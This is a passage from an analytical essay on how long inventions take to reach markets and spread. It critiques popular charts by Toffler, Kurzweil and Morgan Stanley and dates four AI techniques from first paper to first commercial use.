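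If a shorter innovation lag had brought inventions to market ten years sooner, adoption lags would have fallen by about ten years in rich and poor countries alike. Faster spread between countries would have shortened adoption lags mainly in the countries that used to adopt last.

The trend lines that Fink and colleagues fitted help separate the effect of a shorter innovation lag from that of faster spread. Between inventions of 1900 and those of 1980, the typical lag fell by about 10 years in advanced economies and 22 in developing ones. Unless technologies came to spread more slowly among rich countries, which is unlikely, a shorter innovation lag can explain at most about 10 of those 22 years. It could explain much less, since faster spread among rich countries would also reduce their average lag, as would the shift to later start dates.

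A short adoption lag does limit how long the innovation lag can have been, if the adoption lag is measured from the invention. The mobile phone reached the average country 14 years after it was invented, so it must have reached its first market sooner than that. With a long adoption lag, the limit is too loose to be useful. The telegraph took an average of 51 years to reach a country, counting from 1835, but it was in service in the 1840s, so its innovation lag was between 5 and 14 years. The mobile phone's was 6 years. A faster route to market can therefore explain at most 8 of the 37 years between their adoption lags.

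## The time from science to patents and products

Some economists think innovation has become harder because each new inventor has more to learn before adding anything. If they are right, the time from a scientific result to a product that uses it may have grown during the twentieth century, even though other writers at the time said it had shrunk. Most of these economists' evidence concerns how much work an invention takes and how old its inventors are. Fewer studies have measured how long science takes to reach a patent or a product.

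### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones turned this idea into a formal model in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2005). He starts from the observations that nobody is born knowing the latest research and that it keeps advancing. As knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors must either study for longer or master a smaller part of it.

Jones pictures knowledge as a circle, with electronics on one stretch and biochemistry on another. A future inventor chooses how wide a stretch to learn. If b is the share of the circle that the inventor learns, and D is the depth of knowledge at each point, the cost of the education is

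E = (b × D)^ε

where ε is a positive number that sets how steeply the cost rises. Depth in turn depends on how productive the economy's technology is, X:

D = X^δ

If δ is positive, progress adds to what newcomers must learn. Jones allows δ to be negative too, because a new theory can replace or simplify several old ones.

Trained inventors then have ideas at random, and each idea needs knowledge from some stretch of the circle. An inventor whose own stretch is wide enough can work alone, while others need partners. Suppose an idea is equally likely to need any share of the circle. Inventors who each know half of it can carry out half of their ideas alone, and the average team has 1.5 people. If knowledge becomes twice as deep and inventors learn the same total amount, each knows only a quarter of the circle. They can carry out only a quarter of their ideas alone, and the average team grows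 to 2.5 people.

People in the model also compare inventing with an ordinary job. As markets grow, a good idea earns more, so inventors study for longer even if knowledge gets no deeper. A later start is therefore weak evidence of a growing burden of knowledge. Narrower expertise and larger teams are better evidence, because in the model they appear only if knowledge deepens fast enough.

Jones looked for all of these changes in US patents, using the ages of 55,000 inventors. The age at first innovation rose by 0.6 years per decade, and a measure of specialisation rose by 6 percent per decade. American teams grew by 17 percent per decade, a rate that would double their size in about 44 years. Teams were also larger, and expertise narrower, in fields where patents built on more prior knowledge.

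Jones reports that the average age at which great inventors and Nobel Prize winners produced their great innovations rose by six years over the twentieth century. An ageing population of researchers could explain part of that rise even if training had not increased, but it wouldn't explain why inventors became more specialised.

None of this measures the innovation lag, and Jones's model has no lag because he assumes that inventors can carry out an idea instantly and find partners at no cost. These assumptions keep the mathematics simple, but the model can't then predict whether inventions take longer to reach the market.

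One of Jones's examples suggests how the burden of knowledge might lengthen development. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the architecture of the microprocessor but didn't really know how to turn it into a working chip, and the project fell behind. According to the account Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who knew how to do the next step. Finding the right specialist can take time, but a team of specialists can work on several problems at once, so the burden of knowledge could also shorten development.

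### More effort per idea, older inventors and longer lags

A second line of evidence concerns research productivity, the amount of progress per unit of research effort. *The Innovation Paradox* (Sarica and Luo, 2024) reports that a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen in semiconductors, crops and health. Jones makes a similar point about whole economies, where research employment rose dramatically while productivity growth stayed flat.

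Research can become less productive, and researchers can have their best ideas later in life, without any change in the innovation lag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every two years throughout a period, but that the industry needs 1,000 researchers to achieve this at the start and 10,000 at the end. Research productivity has then fallen by 90 percent. Suppose also that the typical researcher's best idea comes at age 39 at the end instead of 33. If a new design took three years to go from a working sample to the first sale at the start, it can still take three years at the end. The innovation lag is the time between the working sample and the first sale, so in that case it would be unchanged.

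Sarica and Luo's own results are also about output. They extracted more than four million technical terms from US patents and found that inventors added new ones at a roughly steady rate between 1981 and 2016. One might expect the rate to accelerate if ideas lead to more ideas. The new terms also became more similar in meaning to existing ones. One of their measures compares each new term with the most similar earlier term, so it tends to show greater similarity as the list grows, even if inventors are as original as before. Their other measure avoids this problem by averaging each new term's similarity to a sample of earlier terms.

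Researchers also dispute whether papers and patents have become less disruptive, meaning less likely to make earlier approaches obsolete. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported a large decline in *Nature* in 2023. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which also found a decline, including some based on product designs or the wording of patents instead of citations. But Park, Leahey and Funk are among the list's five compilers, and the compilers searched mainly for works that cite the 2023 paper or three similar ones, so the count isn't independent confirmation. Holst and colleagues argue that papers recorded as having no references create the decline, and Petersen and colleagues found no clear trend for 1995–2015 after adjusting for other factors. Park and colleagues replied that the decline still appears in Holst's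 data. The dispute bears only indirectly on lags, because disruptiveness is about an invention's effect on later work, not how long the invention took to arrive. A fall in disruptiveness could even shorten the average lag, since small improvements tend to take less time.

### The age of the science that patents cite

Patents offer a more direct measure. Applicants in the United States must disclose earlier work that bears on their invention, including scientific papers. The time between a cited paper's date and the patent's date therefore gives a rough idea of how long the science took to become useful.

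*Understanding the Scientific Heritage of Innovation* (Marx and Fuegi, 2020) extracted 13.1 million citations to scientific articles from the full text of US patents since 1836. It compared these with the references on patents' front pages, which lawyers check carefully because they affect a patent's legal validity. Inventors are more likely to have written the in-text citations themselves. Papers cited on the front page were 14.4 years old on average, and those cited in the text were 16.6 years old. Both averages have risen since 1976. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average age rose from about 8 years in the 1990s to about 15 in 2018.

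Cao and colleagues did the same for research on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. They traced some 70,000 citations from patents to papers at four leading conferences between 1980 and 2018. The average lag from paper to patent was 10.5 years, with a standard deviation of 6.8. The median rose from about 5 years for patents from 1989 to between 10 and 15 years for those from 2014. They also found average lags of 17 years in artificial intelligence, 13 in language processing and 10 in computer vision.

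Both studies group citations by the date of the patent and look back to the paper. As Cao and colleagues intended, this avoids losing slow cases at the end of the data, but the lag could still rise for several other reasons.

The conference papers begin in 1980, so a patent from 1989 could cite one at most 9 years old, while a patent from 2014 could cite one 34 years old. Suppose that, with an unlimited archive, the ages of the papers patents cite would always follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 years, close to the average for all science. The 1980 start would then raise the median age from about 4 years in 1989 to about 9 in 2014, which is at least half of the rise that Cao and colleagues found. UbiComp, one of the four conferences, had lags about three years shorter than the others. It is probably the youngest, since the oldest of its ten most-cited papers dates from 2001,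 compared with 1985 at the largest conference.

This problem doesn't affect the figures for all science, because Marx and Fuegi matched patents to articles published as early as 1800. They connect the rising lag with the growth of the scientific literature, but growth alone can't explain it, because the average age of existing papers rises only if the growth rate falls. If the number of papers published each year rises by a steady 5 percent, the average existing paper is about 20 years old in every decade.

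The way patents cite science can lengthen the measured lag even when inventors use new science as quickly as before. Clancy reports in *How useful is science* that the average patent cited almost no scientific articles in 1980 and now cites about four. If most of the extra citations are to older background reading, they raise the average age of the cited articles. Companies also reuse their references. Marx and Fuegi found that, within the same company and field, front-page citations reappear in later patents 40 percent more often than citations in the text. A company that cites a paper from 2000 in patents of 2005, 2010 and 2015 adds lags of 5, 10 and 15 years to the data, though it first used the science after 5 years.

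Longer and recycled reference lists are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Cao and colleagues also recorded the most recent paper that each patent cited. Longer lists should make that paper newer, but its age rose from less than 5 years in 1989 to around 10 in 2011, before falling slightly. The lag also rose for references added by patent examiners, who have no reason to copy a company's old list. However, the 1980 start affects both checks too.

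Inventors cite their own papers sooner than they cite other people's. In 2018 the average lag from paper to patent was still below 6.3 years for patents that cited the inventor's own papers, and above 14.6 years for all others. But self-citations fell from around 20 percent of the total to 5 percent. With those two lags held constant, that fall alone would raise the average from 12.9 years to 14.2.

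It also isn't entirely clear when the interval ends. Cao and colleagues give the patent's issue date in one place and its filing date in another. If they used the issue date, slower processing at the patent office would make science seem slower to reach industry.

Patents probably cite older science than they used to, but this doesn't necessarily mean that new science takes longer to find a use. A paper that stays useful for decades keeps adding long lags to the average. To measure how long new results take to be used, a study has to start from each paper and look forward to its first use.

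### Sleeping beauties

van Raan (2016), in *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, did this for an unusual group of papers and found the opposite trend. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that other scientists ignore for years and then suddenly begin to cite. Van Raan chose papers from 1980–94 that received at most one citation a year for ten years and at least five a year for the next ten. For those that patents had cited, he measured the time from publication to the first such citation.

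That time fell by about five years over the 15 publication years. Van Raan suggested that people were discovering potentially useful papers earlier, but warned that the lags varied widely.

He grouped papers by publication date, the reverse of Marx and Fuegi's approach, so his later groups had less time to attract a patent before his patent data end in 2012 or 2013. The table pools his three fields (physics, chemistry, and engineering with computer science), counting a paper once for each field it belongs to. The last average includes an estimate for physics based on the field's overall mean.

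| Publication years | Papers cited in patents | Share of all sleeping beauties | Mean years to first patent citation | Half the years available, to 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–82 | 38 | 29% | 14.6 | 16 |
| 1983–85 | 48 | 32% | 14.7 | 14.5 |
| 1986–88 | 38 | 25% | 13.3 | 13 |
| 1989–91 | 70 | 29% | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 1992–94 | 68 | 19% | 10.1 | 10 |

In the last four groups, the average is almost exactly half the time available, which makes it weak evidence about the true lag.

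The smaller share of papers in the last group that appear in patents also suggests that the closing date excluded late citations. If 29 percent of the papers from 1992–94 eventually appear in patents, like those from 1980–82, about 34 are still missing from the list, and each would have waited roughly 20 years or more. Adding them would raise the group's average from 10.1 years to at least 13.4, and most of the decline would disappear. Van Raan suggests instead that companies now spot useful papers before they have slept long enough to qualify. That could also lower the share, but it requires a change in companies' behaviour, while the closing date would lower the share even without one.

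The closing date may not explain the whole fall in the average lag. None of the papers from 1980–82 received its first patent citation after 2008, although the data ran for several more years, so very long waits may be rare. If lags followed a bell curve with that group's mean and spread, a 20-year limit would reduce the average to about 12 years, and the closing date would explain a little over half of the fall. Chance could produce the remaining two-year difference in groups of this size.

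Sleeping beauties are also a poor guide to ordinary science. They were chosen because scientists had neglected them for a decade, so even a real decline would show only that industry had become quicker to notice neglected papers.

Other forward-looking averages depend just as heavily on how long the papers have had to be cited. In Cao and colleagues' data, the average time from a paper's publication to its first patent citation was 7.5 years. Among papers published before 2000, which had more time to be cited, it was 10.4 years. *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023), an article from the news outlet Science|Business, reports a European Research Council finding for papers from projects funded between 2007 and 2016. If those papers had about eight years on average to be cited in a patent, a true mean of 20 years would appear as 3.7. Someone who compared this figure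 with the 10.4 years for older papers might conclude that science now reaches industry almost three times as fast.

The same effect can distort comparisons between countries. WIPO found that scientific papers published since 1985 were first cited in a patent about 10 years after publication, on average. For citations in foreign patents, the average lag was within 8 years for Chinese papers and at least 9 years and 4 months for American ones. Chinese research has grown rapidly in recent years, so more of its papers are new, and a new paper can have been cited by now only if it was cited quickly. WIPO warns that these comparisons need careful interpretation.

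### From one patent to the next

WIPO's clearest evidence of acceleration is about how soon later inventions build on earlier ones. The average time from an invention's first patent filing to its first citation by a patent from another country fell from about 2.8 years in the early 1970s to less than 2 years in 2020. WIPO calls this a halving, which would require a fall to about 1.4 years.

WIPO counted only citations within five years of the filing, so every group had the same window, except that data for some recent years may be incomplete. This removes most of the bias that affects van Raan's figures. But the average can't show whether uses that took more than five years became rarer.

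A growing number of patents could also make the first citation come sooner. Suppose foreign inventors cite a given patent at random times, about once every six or seven years. Among patents cited within five years, the first citation comes after 2.2 years on average. With four times as many foreign inventors, the average falls to 1.4 years, even though no inventor learns of patents any faster.

The number of possible citers grew. Chinese patents cited 8 percent of the cited American inventions from 1991–2000 and 64 percent of those from 2011–20. But the lag stopped falling between the mid-2000s and the mid-2010s, just as Chinese patenting was growing rapidly. WIPO attributes the pause to documents that weren't immediately available in English. It attributes the longer decline to online databases, automatic translation and cheaper communication, which probably helped inventors find one another's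 work sooner.

The lag in biopharmaceuticals started 5 percent shorter than the average for all fields and was 10 percent shorter by the early 2000s, but it then grew to a peak of 25 percent longer than average. With the overall average at around 2 years, that implies a rise from about 1.8 years to 2.5, close to the field's lag in the early 1970s. Information technology, by contrast, went from 5 percent faster than average in 1970 to 15 percent faster in 2020.

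These short lags and the ten-year lag from science to patents can both be right, since inventors may find a competitor's patent within two years but take a decade to find a use for a discovery in physics. Neither figure includes the years between a patent and a product.

### From academic research to a product

A patent can mark the end of a research project long before anyone sells the result. In *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science*, Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues (2019) follow earlier economists in dividing the time from the start of research to the first revenue into a "gestation lag", which lasts until the project is complete, and an "application lag", which lasts from then until commercial use. A study of patents alone would leave out the 12 years between Carlson's first patent application and the first xerographic machine.

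Bastianin and colleagues studied companies that received their first orders from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, between 1995 and 2008. CERN often needs equipment that nobody has made before. Becoming a supplier made a company more likely to patent, but the effect took five to eight years to appear. Learning from advanced science and turning it into something patentable was slow even for these companies, which were in direct contact with the scientists and didn't have to discover the research by reading about it. The estimate covers too short a period to show whether the delay used to be longer.

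In surveys published in 1991 and 1998, Edwin Mansfield found that academic research took an average of 6 to 7 years to lead to a commercial product. He measured the lag partly to calculate society's return on academic research, which depends heavily on it. Research that returns four times its cost earns about 22 percent a year if the return comes after 7 years, but only 10 percent after 14.

Products appeared after 6 or 7 years, while papers are first cited in a patent after about 10, probably because the two methods select different research. A company asked about a product will tend to name the academic work that made a difference to it, while patents also cite papers that made little or none. Cao and colleagues mention interviews in which 36 inventors rated only 44 percent of their patents' scientific citations as important or very important. Mansfield's figure for products is also close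 to the lag of about 6 years for inventors who cite their own papers. An interval of 6 to 7 years is therefore believable for research that a company followed closely and used, but too short for the typical scientific result.

Mansfield's two surveys are the only evidence here that covers the whole period from science to the market. Their averages differ by at most a year, which is too little to establish a trend in either direction, and both surveys date from the end of the century. A comparable figure for the 1920s would have to come from company records or surviving accounts, because the people involved can no longer be surveyed.

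## How the trend became a popular chart

Lynn's figures reached a mass audience in 1970, when the futurist Alvin Toffler used them in *Future Shock*, a bestseller about people overwhelmed by rapid change. Toffler described innovation as a cycle in which someone has a workable idea, someone puts it to practical use, and the result spreads through society and helps produce more ideas. He argued that every step of this cycle had become shorter.

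Bacon (1964), in *A Survey of Some Elements in American Technology*, had already argued that technology was accelerating, but he used travel speeds as evidence rather than lags. Cars and aircraft increased the speed of travel between 1920 and 1960 by about ten times as much as locomotives had between 1829 and 1909. Top speeds can rise no matter how long new vehicles take to reach the market. Toffler also cited travel speeds, but he had figures for the lag itself from Lynn's study.

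Toffler wrote that the time needed to turn a major discovery into a useful technology had fallen by more than 60 percent since the beginning of the century. This matches Lynn's averages, which fell from 37 years to 14, or by 62 percent. But Toffler didn't mention how few innovations were behind each average, or that nearly all of the fall was in the time before companies started development. He also included integrated circuits among Lynn's 20 innovations, all of which were in commercial development by 1950. KLA, which makes equipment for chip factories, dates the invention of the integrated circuit to 1958. Perhaps Lynn meant an earlier kind of circuit.

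For contrast, Toffler described some past inventions that came into use very slowly, but here he measured a different interval for each. He counted the typewriter from its first patent in 1714 until people could buy one, a century and a half later. He counted canned food from its invention until canning became important to the food industry, a measure of wide use. For conic sections, he counted the 2,000 years from Greek geometry to their use in engineering.

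Toffler also cited Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute, who had studied the time from first sale to peak production for electrical appliances. The average was 34 years for appliances introduced before 1920, such as the vacuum cleaner, and 8 years for those introduced between 1939 and 1959, such as the electric frying pan. But an appliance from the middle of the later period had been on sale for only about 21 years when Toffler's book came out. If the true average had stayed at 34 years, the truncation formula would give an observed average of about 9 years for that group. An early peak can also mean that people soon lost interest in the product.

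Later writers repeated the comparison and changed it further. Heylighen (1998), on the website Principia Cybernetica, wrote that vacuum cleaners and refrigerators took 30 to 40 years to reach peak production, while CD players and video recorders had "swept through society" in ten years. The two figures measure different intervals, because sweeping through society isn't the same as reaching peak production.

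### From photography to the transistor

Another often-cited list runs from photography, at 112 years, through the telephone and radio to the transistor, at 5 years. Its first printing is hard to trace, but what some of its figures measure can be inferred from historical dates.

The 112 years for photography fit a start in 1727 and an end in 1839. Art in Society's *Why wasn't photography invented earlier?* explains that Johann Schulze discovered in the 1720s that silver nitrate darkens in light. Photography later used this effect, but Schulze had not made a camera or a lasting picture. According to *A Moment in Time*, Joseph Nicéphore Niépce obtained the first fixed image in 1827, and Louis Daguerre needed another dozen years to make a practical process. Counting from the first fixed image gives 12 years instead of 112.

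The list's 5-year lag for the transistor starts with the working device that Bell's researchers produced in 1947. KLA dates the first American consumer product to use transistors, a Sonotone hearing aid, to 1952. If the list counted from early experiments, as it does for photography, it would start with nineteenth-century work on semiconducting crystals, and the lag would be well over half a century. Even starting with Bell's research programme of the late 1930s would roughly triple the 5-year figure.

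Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated a working telephone in March 1876 and sold his first two in April 1877. These dates come from *The Internet as Hyperbole* (Hannemyr 2003), a study of popular claims about how fast communications technologies spread. The table applies the same rule to all three inventions.

| Invention | First working version | First sale or practical process | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
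| Photography | 1827 | 1839 | 12 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 1877 | 1 |
| Transistor | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |

The telephone is now the fastest of the three. The transistor would look slower still if its first product were the transistor radio, which Time's *How We've Become Digital* dates to 1954. Three inventions can't establish a trend in either direction, but they show that the fall from 112 years to 5 depends on the change of start date. Measuring every invention from its scientific theory wouldn't work either. Edgerton (2008), in *The Shock of the Old*, notes that photography existed long before any theory of the photographic process, so its lag would be negative.

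The list in *How Is Science Done?* is somewhat better evidence of acceleration. Among its 18 innovations, the median lag falls from 25 years for the nine introduced by 1940 to 10 years for the nine introduced later. Right truncation can't explain the fall, because the innovations are grouped by introduction date. But the earlier nine include radar and antibiotics, while the later nine include roll-on deodorant and the instant camera, so the type of invention changed too. The shortest lag was one month, for the medical use of X-rays in the winter of 1895–96.

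### Brimelow's chart of ownership

In 1997 the journalist Peter Brimelow argued in a *Forbes* article, "The Silent Boom", that the share of people who own a technology is a better guide to its progress than its price. His chart plots the percentage of ownership against the years since invention, with one curve for each product, so it measures an adoption lag.

Rob Carlson adapted the chart for his own talks, but in *Diffusion of New Technologies*, on his blog Synthesis, he wrote that there wasn't enough data to say anything definite about how these lags were changing. He suspected they were getting shorter. Some technologies spread quickly and others took many decades. Electric motors, for example, took nearly 20 years to reach 5 percent of American manufacturing and another 20 to reach half.

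The video recorder shows how much the start date matters on a chart like this. Carlson dates its invention to 1952 and says that few people owned one until the late 1970s, when cheaper integrated circuits helped bring down the price. In *Technological acceleration*, an extract from his book *Where Good Ideas Come From*, Johnson says that Sony began research on a consumer model in 1969 and shipped its first Betamax seven years later, and that video recorders became a household necessity in the mid-1980s. The lag to wide ownership is therefore about 33 years from the invention, 16 from the start of Sony's research and 9 from the first Betamax.

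### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil uses adoption times as evidence for a broader theory, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. He sees technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which produced a tool-making species. In both, each stage provides the means to create the next. Engineers used early computers, for example, to design better ones. Each technology eventually reaches its limits, as the vacuum tube did, but a new one replaces it and improvement continues. As technology becomes more useful for its cost, it also attracts more money and people, which speeds up progress further.

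This claim is about technology as a whole, so one slow product doesn't refute it. Kurzweil has estimated that the rate of progress doubles roughly every decade. If adoption follows the same pattern, the time it takes should halve every decade.

Kurzweil's chart of the "mass use of inventions" plots the year of each invention against the number of years until a quarter of Americans used it. The telephone (1876) took about 35 years and the web (1991) about 7, so the time fell fivefold over 115 years, halving about every 50 years. It fell faster at the end of the chart, halving about every 13 years between the personal computer (1975, 16 years) and the web, which is close to his estimate of the halving time.

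But the chart doesn't use the same kind of start date for every technology. It dates the telephone, radio and television from early inventions, and the personal computer, the mobile phone and the web from about the time the public could first use them. The next table compares the chart's figures with the time from public launch to the same level of use. For the telephone, radio, television and the internet, the last column is an estimate from Hannemyr's launch dates and user numbers. For the personal computer and the mobile phone, it keeps the chart's end dates.

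| Technology | Start date on the chart | Years on the chart | Public launch | Years from launch to a quarter of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 35 | 1878 | 31 |
| Radio | 1897 | 31 | 1920 | 7 |
| Television | 1926 | 26 | 1945 | 7 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 16 | 1974 | 17 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 13 | 1983 | 13 |
| Web or internet | 1991 | 7 | 1989 | 9 |

Measured from public launch, the telephone spread slowly, but none of the later technologies spread faster than radio. Most of radio's 31 years passed before public broadcasting began, when people used wireless mainly for messages between ships, armies and individuals. Television's 26 years include the Second World War.

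Counting every technology from its invention also removes much of the decline. The mobile phone takes 23 years from its invention in 1973. The internet takes 29 years from 1969, when its predecessor, the research network ARPAnet, began operating. That is about as long as radio took and slightly longer than television took. The web was a new invention in its own right, as Kurzweil could reply, but it spread over a network that engineers had already spent two decades building, a head start that radio and television did not have.

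### Fifty million users

In the best-known comparison, radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users, television took 13 and the internet took 4. Hannemyr traced these numbers to a graph in a 1997 report by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. The graph plots the number of American users by year and shows radio starting in 1922 and reaching about 50 million users in 1960. That would mean only 28 percent of Americans used radio that year, but other surveys of the time showed far more. The bank cited its own research as the source, and its analysts didn't answer Hannemyr's enquiries.

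In April 1998 the US Commerce Department summarized the graph in a sentence that made its numbers famous. The department kept the American figures for radio and television but counted internet users worldwide. It also moved the internet's start to 1993, when the Mosaic browser made the web easier for non-specialists to use.

The sentence then changed as people copied it. In January 1999 a supplement to the *Observer* gave 37 years for radio, 15 for television and just over 3 for the web. A textbook that cited the supplement said all three figures were worldwide. A newsletter attributed the original numbers to a Goldman Sachs report on Asia, where they supposedly described Asian audiences.

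Hannemyr redid the count, using American census data where he could. He multiplied the number of households with each technology by the average household size, and started each count when the technology first took its familiar public form. That was the first exchange that let subscribers call one another for the telephone, and the arrival of commercial providers for the internet. The table shows his results beside the popular figures. The popular figure for the telephone comes from a 1999 version attributed to Bill Gates.

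| Technology | Popular figure (years to 50 million) | Hannemyr's data (years to 50 million) | 50 million as a share of Americans at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 34 | 43 | 46% |
| Radio | 38 | 9 | 41% |
| Television | 13 | 8 | 31% |
| Internet | 4 | 8 | about 20% |

The last column shows why a fixed number of users is a poor measure. As the population grows, 50 million becomes a smaller share of it and easier to reach. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported in December that just over 50 million Americans used the internet, a little more than a fifth of the population. When radio had 50 million listeners, they made up two fifths of the population. As a share of the population, the internet spread more slowly than radio or television in its first ten years.

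Hannemyr's own figures are rough. He counted everyone in a household as a user, which he thought would exaggerate use of the telephone and the internet most. His start dates are a matter of judgement. The internet already had about 400,000 American users in 1989, while the other technologies had almost none at the start. In 1994 and 1995 it also gained customers from older online services, such as CompuServe and America Online, which together had about 8 million subscribers. The existing users and the customers from older services both make the internet's spread look faster than it was, so correcting for them would strengthen his conclusion.

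The correction didn't stop the claim from spreading. Hannemyr later found that an article in a leading computing journal had cited his paper as proof that the internet had spread far faster than earlier media. The article had quoted the part of his abstract that described the popular belief he was refuting.

### What ChatGPT's 100 million users show

The series now usually ends with ChatGPT and its first 100 million users. WIPO says ChatGPT reached that number within a month, but the usual estimate is about two months from its launch in November 2022. Either is very fast, but 100 million was only a little over 1 percent of the world's population. The telephone reached that share of Americans about five years after the first exchange opened. Measured by share of population, ChatGPT's two months should therefore be compared with five years, rather than with the 43 years the telephone took to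 reach 50 million people.

The remaining difference is still large, and much of it comes from what people had to buy. In 1877 Bell's company charged $20 a year to connect a house to one other building, and somebody had to string the wire. ChatGPT was free to try, and its users already had a computer or phone and an internet connection. It was more like a new programme for people who already owned radios. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in a month also counted as a user, while a telephone subscriber had committed to a year's rent.

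### Colour and high-definition television

A fairer comparison would use similar products from different periods. Johnson compares colour television with high-definition television, which arrived four decades later. Both required viewers to replace an expensive set they already owned to get a better picture, and he says that each took ten years to go from the fringes to the mainstream. He finds a similar pattern in other consumer technologies and calls it the 10/10 rule, meaning a decade to build a new platform and another to reach a mass audience.

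This is a good counterexample to the idea that everything spreads faster, but the rule is less exact than it sounds. American colour broadcasts began in 1954, and it took until the early 1970s for about half of households to have a colour set. Johnson's ten years therefore depend on when one decides that colour had found a mass audience, and counting from the first broadcasts would probably make it slower than high definition. For the DVD, he uses a different end point, counting nine years from the first players until it replaced the video recorder. Radio took much longer than a decade to become a platform if one counts from Oliver Lodge's demonstration of wireless telegraphy in 1894, since public broadcasting began in 1920.

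### Where adoption did become faster

Two changes remain after these corrections. Radio, television and the internet all reached a quarter of Americans much sooner after launch than the telephone did, and software can now spread within months when people already own the equipment to run it. Falling prices may also have helped some hardware spread. Carlson quotes an estimate that prices for electricity and cars fell tenfold in about 70 years, or about 3 percent a year, while computer prices fell tenfold in 35 years, or about 6 percent a year.

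Neither change amounts to a steady acceleration. The personal computer and the mobile phone took longer to spread than radio, despite falling prices. The popular charts also leave out slow recent technologies, such as electric cars, which took an average of 37 years to reach a country, and solar panels, which took 56. A chart from 2001 that requires use by a quarter of the population can include an invention from 1991 only if it reached that share within ten years.

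These charts are an even weaker guide to the time from invention to first sale. The 50-million series mostly starts when the public could already use the technology, so it leaves out the time before launch. Brimelow's and Kurzweil's charts include that time for some technologies, but combine it with the years of spread that followed. On Kurzweil's chart, television's 26 years cover 19 before its postwar launch and 7 after it. The web's 7 years come almost entirely after it opened to the public.

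## Does the trend predict near-zero lags for AI?

A straight line through Lynn's average times from discovery to market reaches zero in about 1986. Extended to 2026, it gives a lag of minus 17 years, which is impossible. Other curves fit the same averages about as closely as random variation allows, and they give lags of roughly 4 to 10 years for 2026. A forecaster therefore can't use the trend to predict how soon a new AI technique will reach the market.

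### Extending the two trends

The average lag fell from 37 years in Lynn's first group (1885–1919, midpoint 1902) to 14 years in his last (labeled 1945–64, midpoint 1954). If it had kept falling at that rate, about 0.44 years per year, it would have reached zero around 1986. But companies had begun developing every innovation in the last group by 1950, and dating that group to 1945–50 makes the projected year about 1975.

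A line through Agarwal and Gort's first and last average entry lags, 33 and 3.4 years, also reaches zero in about 1986. The match is a coincidence, because Lynn's interval ends when a product goes on sale, which is when the entry lag starts.

A constant percentage decline never reaches zero. Lynn's averages fell by about 1.8 percent a year, which gives a lag of 3.7 years for 2026. The entry lag fell by about 3 percent a year, which gives 0.8 years. Lags could also fall towards a minimum, F, that no company can get below. If t is the year, that curve is

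lag = F + (37 − F) × ((14 − F) / (37 − F))^((t − 1902) / 52.5)

When F is zero, this is the constant percentage decline. The table compares four curves that all pass through Lynn's first and last averages.

| Curve | Lag for 1932, where Lynn found 24 (years) | Lag for 2026 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 23.9 | −17.3 |
| Constant percentage decline | 21.2 | 3.7 |
| Decline towards a minimum of 5 years | 20.5 | 6.6 |
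| Decline towards a minimum of 10 years | 19.1 | 10.3 |

The straight line comes closest to Lynn's middle average, but it is the only one of the four curves that must be wrong. The other three miss by 3 to 5 years, less than the likely chance error of about 6 years in each average, so we can't use these three averages to choose between the curves.

The forecast also depends on whether one extends the trend in the total lag or the separate trends in its two parts, incubation and commercial development. At a constant percentage decline, incubation would take 1.7 years by 2026 and commercial development 3.2 years, for a total of 4.9 years. That is about a third more than the 3.7 years from extending the total. If the declines are linear instead, incubation reaches zero in 1977 and commercial development in about 2086.

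A minimum lag is plausible for some kinds of product. A drug trial has to last long enough for patients to get better or worse, and a factory takes time to build. Software avoids both delays, but its developers still have to train and test it. Lynn's figures can't show how low the minimum is, because his averages were still falling at the end of the period he covered.

Even a correct average would poorly predict the lag for any one invention. If lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 3.7 years, about a quarter of inventions reach the market within a year, and one in 15 takes more than ten years.

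### Four AI techniques under one rule

Comparing AI with these figures requires dating every case by the same rule. Here, each lag runs from the first published paper that showed a technique working to a company's first announced paid or routine use of it.

The transformer is a neural-network design in which a model weighs each word of a passage against the others. Google researchers published it in June 2017. In October 2019 Google announced that it was using BERT, a transformer model, to interpret search queries.

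Also in June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two outputs from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. In January 2022, OpenAI made models trained with human feedback the default for its paying developers.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from an image step by step, which lets them make a picture from pure noise. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published the idea in March 2015, and OpenAI began charging for its diffusion-based image generator, DALL·E 2, in July 2022.

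The newest of the four techniques is reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. The model writes out a long series of steps, and training rewards it for reaching correct answers. OpenAI announced its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024 and released a preview version to paying users the same day.

| Technique | First published demonstration | First announced commercial use | Lag (years) | Lag if the clock starts in 1986 (years) |
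|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion image models | March 2015 | July 2022 | 7.3 | 36 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | October 2019 | 2.3 | 33 |
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | January 2022 | 4.6 | 35 |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | September 2024 | September 2024 | 0 | 38 |

The four lags average 3.6 years, almost exactly what a constant percentage decline in Lynn's averages predicts. This doesn't confirm the trend, because the match disappears if the dates change slightly. Companies may also have used some of these techniques earlier without announcing it. All four are famous successes, and the table couldn't include a technique from 2017 that hasn't been used yet.

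The lag falls from 7.3 years to an average of 3.5 and then to zero when the cases are sorted by invention date. When they are sorted by introduction date, it is 2.3 years for 2019, an average of 6 for 2022, and zero for 2024. Without o1, the lag shortens in the first ordering but lengthens in the second.

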